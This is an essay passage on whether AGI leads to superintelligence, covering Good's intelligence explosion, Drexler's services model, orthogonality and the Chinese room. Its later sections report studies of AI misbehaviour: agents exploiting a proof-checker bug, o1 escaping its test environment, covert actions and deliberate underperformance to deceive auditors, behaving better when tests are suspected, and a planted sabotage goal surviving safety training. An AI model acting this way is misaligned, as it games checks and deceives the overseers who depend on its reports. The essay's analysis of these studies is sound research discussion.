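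Faster thinking speeds up a whole project by less, because some of the time goes on waiting for cells to grow or factories to make parts. If a fraction f of a project is unavoidable waiting and everything else goes s times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. For example, if a ten-year project includes one year of waiting, working at 20 times human speed shrinks the other nine years to about five months. The project then takes nearly a year and a half, which is about seven times faster. Even a system that thought infinitely fast would need the year of waiting, so the project could go at most ten times faster. If waiting took up a fifth of the time, the limit would be five times, and no system could meet the tenfold condition for ASI on that project by thinking faster.

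Extra copies help only if the work can be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where someone working ten times faster would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find the fact only a little sooner than one. A fast enough mind could also do divisible work one part at a time, so speed seems at least as useful as numbers. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things and approach problems differently. Copies of one model may lack this advantage because they start with the same knowledge and are likely to make the same mistakes. Whether a group of copies can become much more intelligent than its members is still an open question.

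Better judgement could reduce the waiting, which speed and numbers cannot do. If a system chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the year of waiting would become six months, and the limit would rise from ten times faster to twenty times faster.

### Whether quantity can become quality

History gives some reason to think that enough human-level work can produce what looks like higher intelligence. Nobody in 1600 could have worked out general relativity, but people managed it after a few centuries of building on earlier results. Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence he describes (speed, collective and quality) differ in "direct reach", because each is better suited to some tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. His claim about indirect reach assumes that human-level minds can invent a better kind of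 mind, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

The quality form of superintelligence is defined by what people can do in practice. In theory, a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one, but at one step a second, a million billion steps would take more than 30 million years.

Adding more people often does not make up for a lack of skill. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. More voters of the same strength would probably not have changed the result, because a vote selects the most popular move, which may not be the best.

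The advantage of running many copies of an AGI depends heavily on whether they can recognize a good answer when one of them finds it. If each copy has one chance in 10,000 of proving a theorem, and the attempts are independent, 10,000 copies have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. A computer can then check the attempts and discard the failures. No similar check can pick out the best of 10,000 business strategies, or identify which new scientific concept will prove fruitful in thirty years. More copies also don't help prove a theorem if all of them lack an idea that the proof needs.

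One hypothesis in *From AGI to ASI*, the "abstraction barrier", is that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The paper describes a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, and calls it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. This is an untested intuition, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because no individual before Newton could have done it either. In 2025, Hassabis proposed a better test, which is whether an AI could arrive at general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. He thought the AI systems of 2025 clearly could not.

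The paper accepts that the barrier might hold each individual AI at about human level, but argues that millions or billions of copies running much faster than people would still amount to superintelligence. By that standard, AGI could become superintelligence without any change in kind. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would require more than extra copies and speed, at least in fields where good ideas are hard to recognize.

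### Whether AGI has to come first

People usually expect AI to reach the human level and then pass it. Bostrom compares progress to a train that will probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. In this comparison, human-level AI is a brief stage, but every system still follows the same path.

If AGI means a system at least as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, every superintelligence is also an AGI, so AGI cannot arrive later than superintelligence, though in principle the two could arrive together. If AGI instead means a system with roughly the same abilities as a person, developers could build a superintelligence without ever building an AGI.

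The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behavior on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Schneider contrasts this with "savant systems", which surpass people in at least one respect but fall below them in others, and classes chatbots among them. To become strict AGI, a chatbot would have to improve where it is weak and be "dumbed down" where it is strong, and no developer has a reason to dumb it down. Schneider warns that superintelligence may catch people off guard if they wait for a machine that acts just like them as a sign that it is near.

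Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even if intelligence formed a single scale, different systems could take different routes up it. Every climber has to pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit, but they don't all have to take the same path.

If a person scores 3 on each of two abilities, a savant system might start at (8, 1), improve to (8, 3) and then reach (8, 8). At (8, 3) it becomes an AGI in the looser sense, though it is already far beyond people in one ability. How soon it becomes superintelligent depends on how quickly the weaker ability improves. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* argues that a machine would be superintelligent as soon as the quality of its thinking reached the human level, because it already has superhuman speed and memory. This is plausible for work that mainly needs speed and memory, such as searching case law. But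 a system with ordinary taste will mostly write ordinary novels, even if it writes them a thousand times faster than a person.

### Mathematics as a savant skill

AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit Schneider's description well. *From AGI to ASI* lists several, by different systems. One is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that solutions to the equations can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. OpenAI also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

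Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for years without solving them, so the systems did better on them than the whole field had. That doesn't show that AI meets the standard for ASI even within mathematics, because tens of thousands of coordinated experts never spent a decade on any one of these problems. Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. The paper borrows the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing space of ideas and creating a new one. It suggests that AI's new theorems are mostly exploration, whereas relativity and quantum theory created new spaces.

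The same paper finds that current models are still limited in their ability to learn continually, handle very long contexts and plan robustly. They also invent facts and can be misled by instructions hidden in the text they read, though newer models do better on both. AI therefore still can't reliably learn on the job as an office trainee does, even though it has proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove.

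This is strong evidence that superhuman ability in a difficult field can come before AGI, at least on definitions of AGI that require lasting memory. It doesn't show that superintelligence can, since that requires superhuman ability in more than one field. But a system may not need to be superintelligent, or even an AGI, to speed up the development of superintelligence.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

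Good's argument of 1965 has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design machines even better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

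In the passage Bostrom quotes, Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step needs an assumption that Good leaves out. A machine that surpasses people at design can design better machines than people can. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it should be able to improve on their work, and therefore on itself. This inference is reasonable unless the machine is already close to the best possible, or its makers found it by a long and lucky search that even a better designer could not easily repeat.

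The first step is stronger than the argument requires, because the later steps depend only on the machine surpassing people at designing machines. A system that was superhuman at AI research but hopeless at poetry and diplomacy could start an intelligence explosion just as well. Conversely, a system that surpassed people at everything except AI research might count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions, without starting an explosion. Generality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the process Good describes.

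AI research is a fairly broad skill that requires mathematics, programming and judgement about which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. Current systems are strongest at mathematics and programming. *From AGI to ASI* reports that AI translated about 500,000 lines of a program called Bun into another programming language in under two weeks, and that it has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. The paper considers it plausible that weak forms of self-improvement are already under way, with people still involved at every stage.

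An explosion in the ability to design AI would not necessarily extend to other abilities. If one deep ability governs performance on most tasks, an AI system that became better at AI research would also become better at medicine. If abilities improve separately, the system would have to build a medical AI as a separate project, and might have to wait for medical data. The first generations could then be far better at AI design than at other tasks, and general superintelligence would come later or not at all.

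The weakest step is from the fourth to the fifth, because an endless series of improvements can add up to a small total gain. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 100, and the next generations add 20, 10, 5 and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 140. If each generation is instead 20% better than the last, the tenth successor reaches about 620. The time each generation takes also matters. If the first takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. *From AGI to ASI* uses the term "hyperbolic" for this last kind of growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, and predicts that physical limits will slow it long before it becomes infinite. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on the size and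 timing of the improvements, and his argument gives no reason to expect one pattern rather than another.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

AI researchers would also have to wait for large training runs to test their ideas and for factories to make better chips. If this waiting takes up a tenth of the time in AI research, even infinitely fast researchers would make the research only ten times faster. A decade of progress would then take a year, which would still be dramatic, but it would be a single acceleration rather than an explosion. To go further, the researchers would have to find ways to learn as much from smaller or fewer experiments.

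Another objection is that research gets harder as a field matures. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The paper replies that the number of artificial researchers could grow much faster than that. With effective computing power growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. The tenfold figure includes growth in spending, as the paper acknowledges. Without it, the paper's figures give growth of 4.5 times a year, and the same increase would take almost two years, which is still far quicker than training people. But the calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, and their experiments would need some of the same computers.

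Some evidence suggests that adding researchers achieves very little. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. By the commenter's rough estimate, the number of scientists grew about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter attributes this to poor organization, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. If so, 10,000 more human-level researchers would add almost nothing unless they shared results better, as copies of the same AI might well do.

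A physicist in the same discussion offers a different explanation, that the easy discoveries run out. The first experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, involved attaching a few wires to a flake, and it won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required a stack of several perfectly clean layers, with wires in exact positions. If so, faster researchers would run out of easy discoveries sooner, and better organization would not help much.

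The count of "significant" advances may mislead, since histories of science have room for only so many per century. The physicist also doubts that science would progress as quickly if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That doubt seems right, so the number of researchers must matter, even if each additional researcher adds less than the last.

Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. The group's recorded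 successes went up although its mathematics had not improved. A developer who selected the next generation of AI by such a score would get systems better at exploiting the checker. People can catch such errors while they still understand the work, but checking becomes harder once the systems are better at the work than any human judge.

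## Capable systems with and without goals of their own

Good's proviso that an ultraintelligent machine should be "docile enough" to help people control it makes sense only if the machine might have aims of its own. Being good at reaching a goal is different from having one, but the assumption is natural because every highly capable being people know has aims of its own. A chess program searches for the best move in any position it gets, but doesn't try to arrange more games or stop anyone from deleting it. Its goal is part of the task and lasts only until the game ends, whereas a person who loves chess keeps the goal between games and saves up for tournaments.

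There are degrees of agency between these two. An AI agent that books a trip chooses its own steps, but the customer supplies the goal, and the agent stops once the trip is booked. The dispute is about whether a machine with general or superhuman ability would also keep goals from one task to the next and act on them without being asked.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that highly capable AI need not have goals of its own. Drexler, then at Oxford, thought that most writers had pictured superintelligence as a single rational agent, an idealized human decision maker, and had paid too little attention to how developers build AI. Companies were already selling translation, speech recognition and search as services. In Sotala's (2020) summary, a service delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded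 time.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, because people write about all of them. But its task would still be to turn one text into another, and the extra knowledge would improve its translations without giving it any other goal. On this view, intelligence is a property of performance, and the phrase "a superintelligence" wrongly suggests a single entity that has it. Many systems could together perform at a superhuman level, just as many doctors together provide a city's medical care.

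Drexler's set of services becomes general because it includes a service that develops new ones. This also changes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, because AI could speed up AI research one task at a time, and the systems doing the research would not have to be the ones that improved.

Drexler counts coordinating other services, and even building agents on request, as services. Almost by definition, then, a comprehensive set of services could do everything an AGI could. His more debatable claims are that services would be easier to develop than a single self-improving agent with the same abilities, and that nobody would have a strong practical reason to prefer the agent.

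### One drug project, organized in two ways

Suppose a company wants a drug for a liver disease. It could give the whole project to one AI agent, or divide the work among services.

| Stage | One agent | A set of services |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Picks a protein to block and starts work | One model proposes 20 proteins, others criticize the list, and managers choose three |
| Designing molecules | Orders the molecules it expects to work | One service generates candidates and another predicts side effects |
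| Laboratory tests | Runs the laboratory and changes experiments as results come in | A service carries out an agreed batch of tests within a budget |
| Patient trials | Recruits patients and adjusts the trial | A service drafts the trial plan, and physicians and regulators approve it |
| An unexpected side effect | Revises its own plan | A monitoring service reports the problem, and managers ask for new plans |

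A single agent running a project that lasts for years needs a goal that lasts as long. If separate services do the work instead, each can stop once it has delivered its list, forecast or test results.

Drexler discusses a similar case from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research consists of many jobs, and that the law already requires human oversight of several. A company that skipped the oversight would not be doing the same job faster. This answer works for a company that wants to sell its drug legally, but not for a user who doesn't care about that.

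In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system. This is easier to imagine today, because a single language model can read papers, write code and plan experiments. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler concedes that language models had diverged far from anything he anticipated, but maintains that his abstract model fits them quite well. In another essay, he explains that it fits because it separates roles, any or all of which one large model could fill.

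This rescues the services model but weakens one of its safeguards. Drexler relies on independent critics to catch bad or deceptive proposals, and he lists conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier, such as being few in number, being similar and having a shared history. If copies of one model propose the drug, predict its side effects and monitor the trial, they are as similar as systems can be, and even without colluding they may all overlook the same danger.

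### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence could in principle have making paperclips as its final goal. If the thesis is right, a machine would not become benevolent simply by becoming intelligent enough.

The orthogonality thesis is independent of the claim that intelligence needs no goals, though people sometimes confuse the two. If every intelligent system had to have a final goal, but that goal could be anything, the thesis would be true and the other claim false. If intelligent systems could lack goals, but any system with goals would become benevolent once it was intelligent enough, the thesis would be false and the other claim true. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler calls intelligence and goals "orthogonal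 dimensions" and explains that a system can be highly intelligent without autonomous goals, which is a different claim from Bostrom's thesis. Both claims are about what is possible, not what developers will build or what training will produce.

Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to seek some of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and it is central to arguments about loss of control. Drexler points out that it applies to goals that concern the future. If nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, a highly intelligent system could have a goal as small as translating one sentence, and it would gain nothing from acquiring a data center. Drexler's argument is reassuring about the separate services in the drug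 project, but much less so about the single agent, whose goal would take years to reach.

An AI can make consistent choices without having lasting goals. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximizing the expected value of some "utility function", which assigns a number to each outcome. Some people infer that a sufficiently rational AI would be a single-minded maximizer, but the theorem doesn't restrict what the function is about. As Drexler observes, a system that never acts satisfies the conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no other choices to be inconsistent with. A translator's function could assign 1 to a correct translation of the current sentence and 0 to anything else.

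### Why people build agents anyway

Much of the case against services is about competition. Karnofsky had earlier argued that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and displays the answer, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky meant this as reassurance, since programmers can leave out the last step, but anyone with a good enough tool can also turn it into an agent by adding that step.

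Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will turn tool AIs into agents because agents are more useful. Faster software cannot shorten the wait for human approval, which could account for half the delay in a trading system. In chess contests where players could use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the humans on the opposing side.

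The drug project shows how the pressure to remove people grows. Suppose it takes ten years, and six months of that are spent waiting for people to make decisions. Removing the people would save only 5% of the time. If AI then did everything else ten times faster, the other nine and a half years would shrink to about eleven months, and the same six months would be more than a third of the total. Patient trials make such a speedup unlikely, since a treatment that takes two years to show its effects would still take two years. The pressure to remove people is therefore weaker in medicine than in trading.

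Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 tests on ten candidate drugs. A fixed plan gives each drug 100 tests. A system that drops the seven worst after 20 tests each can give the three best about 287 each. Gwern adds a general proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, provided that it can learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose not to act.

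Gwern's argument supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because he counts many things as actions, including "attention", the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Translation systems use attention but have no aim beyond translating the sentence. Choosing what to compute or test can make a system more capable without giving it a goal that outlasts the task.

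The commercial argument has held up better. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% said they were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" may involve little commitment, but the survey clearly shows interest. Drexler can reply that these are mostly agents for bounded tasks, which the services model includes. Strong demand for agents with open-ended goals would count against that model. Some customers may want, for example, software that earns as much money as possible, by any method it can find, with no further instructions. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists when people would want agents among the important questions that Drexler says little about.

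### Whether long tasks require wanting

Long projects rarely go as planned, so a system that finishes one has to notice obstacles and find ways around them. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* links this ability to wanting in a behavioral sense, regardless of what the system feels, if anything. In the discussion, one person objects that someone could devise a plan to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply is that this changes the question, which is whether anyone could devise such a plan without wanting anything at all.

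The reply is fair, but "anything at all" includes wanting to finish making the plan, which is far less than wanting to carry it out. A system can also persist at a task without having any goals outside it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests in which the security company Irregular asked a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI to carry out 13 simulated cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once each, which involved moving between machines, repairing its own scripts and working through a chain of dependent steps. It persisted in pursuing an objective that the testers had supplied.

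An arrangement of people and software can also provide the persistence. If managers learn in the third year of the drug project that the leading compound is toxic, they can give a planning service the new facts and ask for a new plan. The service doesn't need to remember the project or care about it. But if somebody automates these requests, so that every new result triggers a new plan and the software carries it out, the whole arrangement pursues the goal much as a single agent would.

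In a short FAQ, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "AGI" for something that figures things out and acts on them. This definition makes agency part of AGI, so it excludes the oracle that Chen and colleagues describe, which only answers questions. This choice of words can't show whether a very capable oracle is possible, but it points to a difficulty for oracles. A scientist who solves a hard problem has usually decided many times what to try next and when to give up, and it isn't clear how much of that a system could do without, in some sense, working toward a goal.

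### Goals that nobody specified

Training may also produce goals that developers didn't ask for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. On this view, rewarding success on hard problems strengthens whatever leads to success, including a tendency to find ways around obstacles, and engineers can't simply choose to keep the success without the drive.

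Drexler replies that AI development selects for different things than evolution did. An animal that fails to survive leaves no descendants, so survival shaped everything about animals. Developers adjust a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, not its chances of survival. Drexler compares the resulting systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. He expects such systems to show "responsive agency" by default, applying their abilities when someone gives them a task or a role.

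The comparison explains why we shouldn't expect a system to have a survival instinct just because it is intelligent. But training a system on one measure of success can still give it quite different goals. Evolution, for example, selected for leaving descendants, and it produced people who want to write symphonies and use contraception.

Drexler accepts that language models, which learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, can reproduce those patterns when the context suggests it. Design choices, commercial pressure and training by trial and error can also lead to goal-directed behavior. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers could change. The essay therefore supports the claim that capability does not inevitably lead to lasting goals, which is more modest than the claim in its title.

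### Whether services add up to one agent

A large group of services might behave as though it had lasting goals, even if no single service has them. Drexler calls the case for treating any such group as one agent "extraordinarily weak", since a group of rational agents need not have consistent preferences. Suppose three services choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote, two plans at a time. The first service ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Although each service's ranking is consistent, the group has no best plan, so it cannot be maximizing anything.

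This refutes the claim that groups of agents must form a single agent. It does not show that useful groups will stay divided, because an organization that kept returning to the same choices would soon appoint someone to decide. A coordinating service with a budget and the task of keeping the drug project moving would fill that role, and it might need most of the single agent's abilities. Drexler agrees that combinations of services could implement an agent, and that problematic agents might emerge unintentionally. He compares the second, more diffuse possibility to an economy, which acquires resources and improves its technology without anyone in charge intending it to.

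Another problem, described in *Tools want to become agents*, arises when an owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources the owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better than anyone else at doing the work. The plan most likely to produce a drug may therefore be to put the tool in charge of the laboratory. The owner could refuse, but a company that ranked plans only by their chance of success would keep ranking this one first.

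### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to understand the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no task to accomplish in the world, and its training should reward accurate probabilities whether or not anyone likes the answers.

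For example, the drug company might ask how likely a compound is to damage the liver. If the data give a 70% probability to a theory that predicts damage in 10% of such compounds, and a 30% probability to one that predicts it in 60%, the answer is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. A system that kept only the more likely theory would give an overconfident estimate of 10%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail is meant to make agents safer, given that people will build them, so it partly answers Gwern's economic argument. Gwern's point about learning is harder to answer, because good science includes choosing experiments. Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much they would reveal and leave people to run them, though this would be slower. The design also can't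 prevent misuse by itself. Someone could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to produce a result and connect the answers to software that carries out those actions.

### Do current models have stable goals?

To show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same end in many unrelated situations, without a prompt that suggests that end. Most published evidence concerns behavior that is easier to demonstrate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, run with the evaluation group Apollo Research, that measured how often models took "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training the models to reason about rules against scheming cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

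A covert action can serve a goal that the prompt supplied. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements or underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. But the goals stated in its instructions strongly influenced how often it deceived. One would expect this from a system that adopts the goals it is given and pursues them too hard. The deception is still a safety problem, but it isn't evidence of a goal that the model brings to every task.

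The drop in covert actions is also hard to interpret, because some of it may reflect better behavior in tests only. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, models often reasoned that they were probably being tested. Covert actions increased when researchers removed such thoughts from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later safety training suppressed the sabotage, but certain prompts brought it back. This shows that a goal can survive training meant to remove it, but not that ordinary training creates such goals, since the researchers had put this one there.

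The most suggestive evidence so far comes from GLM-5.3, the model in Irregular's cyberattack tests. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of Apollo Research's standard evaluations, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For instance, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely, or about what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

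A purely bounded service has no use for such reasoning, because it extends beyond the present task. A model with bad goals would need such reasoning in order to fake good behavior during training and so keep those goals. In these examples, however, GLM-5.3 appeared to think it was protecting what its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of trial-and-error training, in which models learn to work out what will earn a reward. Such training could lead a model to talk about future versions without having any settled preference about them.

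The GLM-5.3 transcripts therefore show that a model can consider its own future unprompted, which weakens the claim that current models attend only to the task in front of them. They do not establish that the model has the same goals from one conversation to the next, or that it would give up anything to protect them. Researchers could test this by offering the model the same choice in many unrelated settings, some with a reward for giving up the goal, and repeating the tests after training it toward a different goal. A preference that persisted throughout, even when the model had no sign that it was being tested, would be good evidence of a lasting goal. If the preference changed with the wording of the prompt, Drexler's "responsive agency" would describe the model better.

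## Human-likeness, understanding and consciousness

A machine with no lasting goals could still resemble a mind in other ways. It might think as people do, understand what words mean, or have experiences. Most definitions of AGI require none of these, but a machine might acquire them as it becomes more capable.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it thinks like us, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do in tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A chatbot may be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange, while Bostrom's sped-up simulation of a human brain would be inwardly familiar but outwardly very strange. Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. Dogs are more familiar to most people than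 octopuses are, and a student may find a roommate's mind more familiar than that of someone who can name the weekday of any date in the past century.

The Turing test measures how human a machine seems in typed conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block illustrates how easily a mindless machine can pass for a person with a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program asked what else came to mind about their father, because "father" ranked above "everybody" on its list. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room.

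An AGI doesn't have to think the way humans do. Block makes this point with Martians who behave just as humans do but turn out to think by quite different mechanisms, much like the alien that Chen and colleagues imagine. An AGI has to behave like a human only to the extent that a definition requires it to succeed at the tasks people succeed at, and it can do those tasks in its own way.

Machines also make mistakes that no person would make. Researchers can get an image-recognition program to give a photograph an absurd label by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, concluded that such programs had not learned the real concepts and were only a "Potemkin village". In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the altered images that people cannot see. The absurd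 label therefore comes from an unfamiliar way of classifying pictures and doesn't show that the program is guessing.

A strange error would show a general lack of intelligence only if abilities came in a fixed order, like school grades, so that failing a first-grade question ruled out tenth-grade ability. Otherwise it shows a blind spot, which may still be a good reason not to use the system, for instance if it recognizes pedestrians by a feature that disappears in the rain. But if new errors turn up wherever testers look, they count against the system's generality.

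Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain strange because its construction and history are so unlike ours. But training on human writing tends to make AI more like us, at least outwardly. Two of the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested already resembled people in which tasks were hard for them, though this doesn't show whether they solved the tasks the way people do.

### The Chinese room

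Searle begins his argument about understanding by imagining himself alone in a locked room, unable to read Chinese. He receives sheets of Chinese characters and uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, based only on their shapes. Although he doesn't know it, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the Chinese.

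Searle argues that no program is sufficient for understanding, but he does not claim that machines cannot think. He counts brains as machines, and allows that another machine could think if its internal causal powers were equivalent to a brain's. According to Wikipedia's *Chinese room*, his argument also sets no limit on how much intelligence a machine can display. If Searle is right, a computer could meet every performance-based definition of AGI without understanding anything.

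The "systems reply" to Searle is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answers that if he memorized the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer shows that the man would be unaware of any understanding, but not that there would be none, because the memorized program might support a second mind that he has no access to. Both the second mind and the memorization sound far-fetched. A program that could discuss any story would be far too long for anyone to work through by hand, so intuitions about someone shuffling a few sheets of paper are a poor guide to it. However, the systems reply only identifies what might understand, and gives no positive reason to think that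 it does.

Another reply is to put the program in a robot with a camera, so that its symbol for "hamburger" has some connection with hamburgers. Searle responds that the man would receive the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols. That is true, but if a word's meaning depends partly on its connection with things in the world, the robot's symbols could have meanings the man doesn't know.

In a third reply, the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle objects that this reproduces the pattern of firing without the brain's causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. However, a simulated calculation is a real calculation and gives the right sum. The dispute depends on whether simulating understanding produces understanding, as with calculation, or fails to, as with rain, and the Chinese room cannot settle this question.

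### Block's lookup table

Block's argument, which uses a table of stored answers like Maudlin's, is narrower and harder to resist. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every conversation people could type in an hour where one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the wit in its answers came from the programmers.

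Block defends this verdict with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once people learn this, they stop treating the moves as evidence of Jones's talent. Performance can therefore be misleading even under the ordinary concept of intelligence, so Block is not inventing a new meaning for the word.

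Searle's argument, if it works, applies to all programs. Block's denies intelligence only to machines that produce their answers in certain ways, and he expects that a machine with its own general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would be intelligent. Block's lookup table therefore gives no reason to deny that a language model is intelligent merely because it is a program, though it does make how the model produces its answers relevant to the question.

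An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. A smaller table could store only one reply to each remark, so that the number of conversations depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it would still have to cover 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

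Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. But this possibility does not make behavior poor evidence about machines people can build, because a real system that handles a wide range of new problems cannot have stored all the answers and must be doing something more economical. This reasoning works best for long and demanding tasks. Block suggests that in casual conversation, a modest table combined with Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.

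### Whether a definition has to mention learning or structure

Adding learning to the test would not expose Block's machine. A judge could spend half an hour teaching it an invented card game and then ask for its best move. Its lookup table would contain a good answer because the programmers had written out every possible lesson beforehand, so the machine would appear to learn quickly.

An evaluator using Chollet's measure would expose it, but only because they would have to find out what the designers built in or what the training data contained. Learning efficiency in Chollet's sense therefore depends partly on a system's history, and nobody can measure it from behavior alone.

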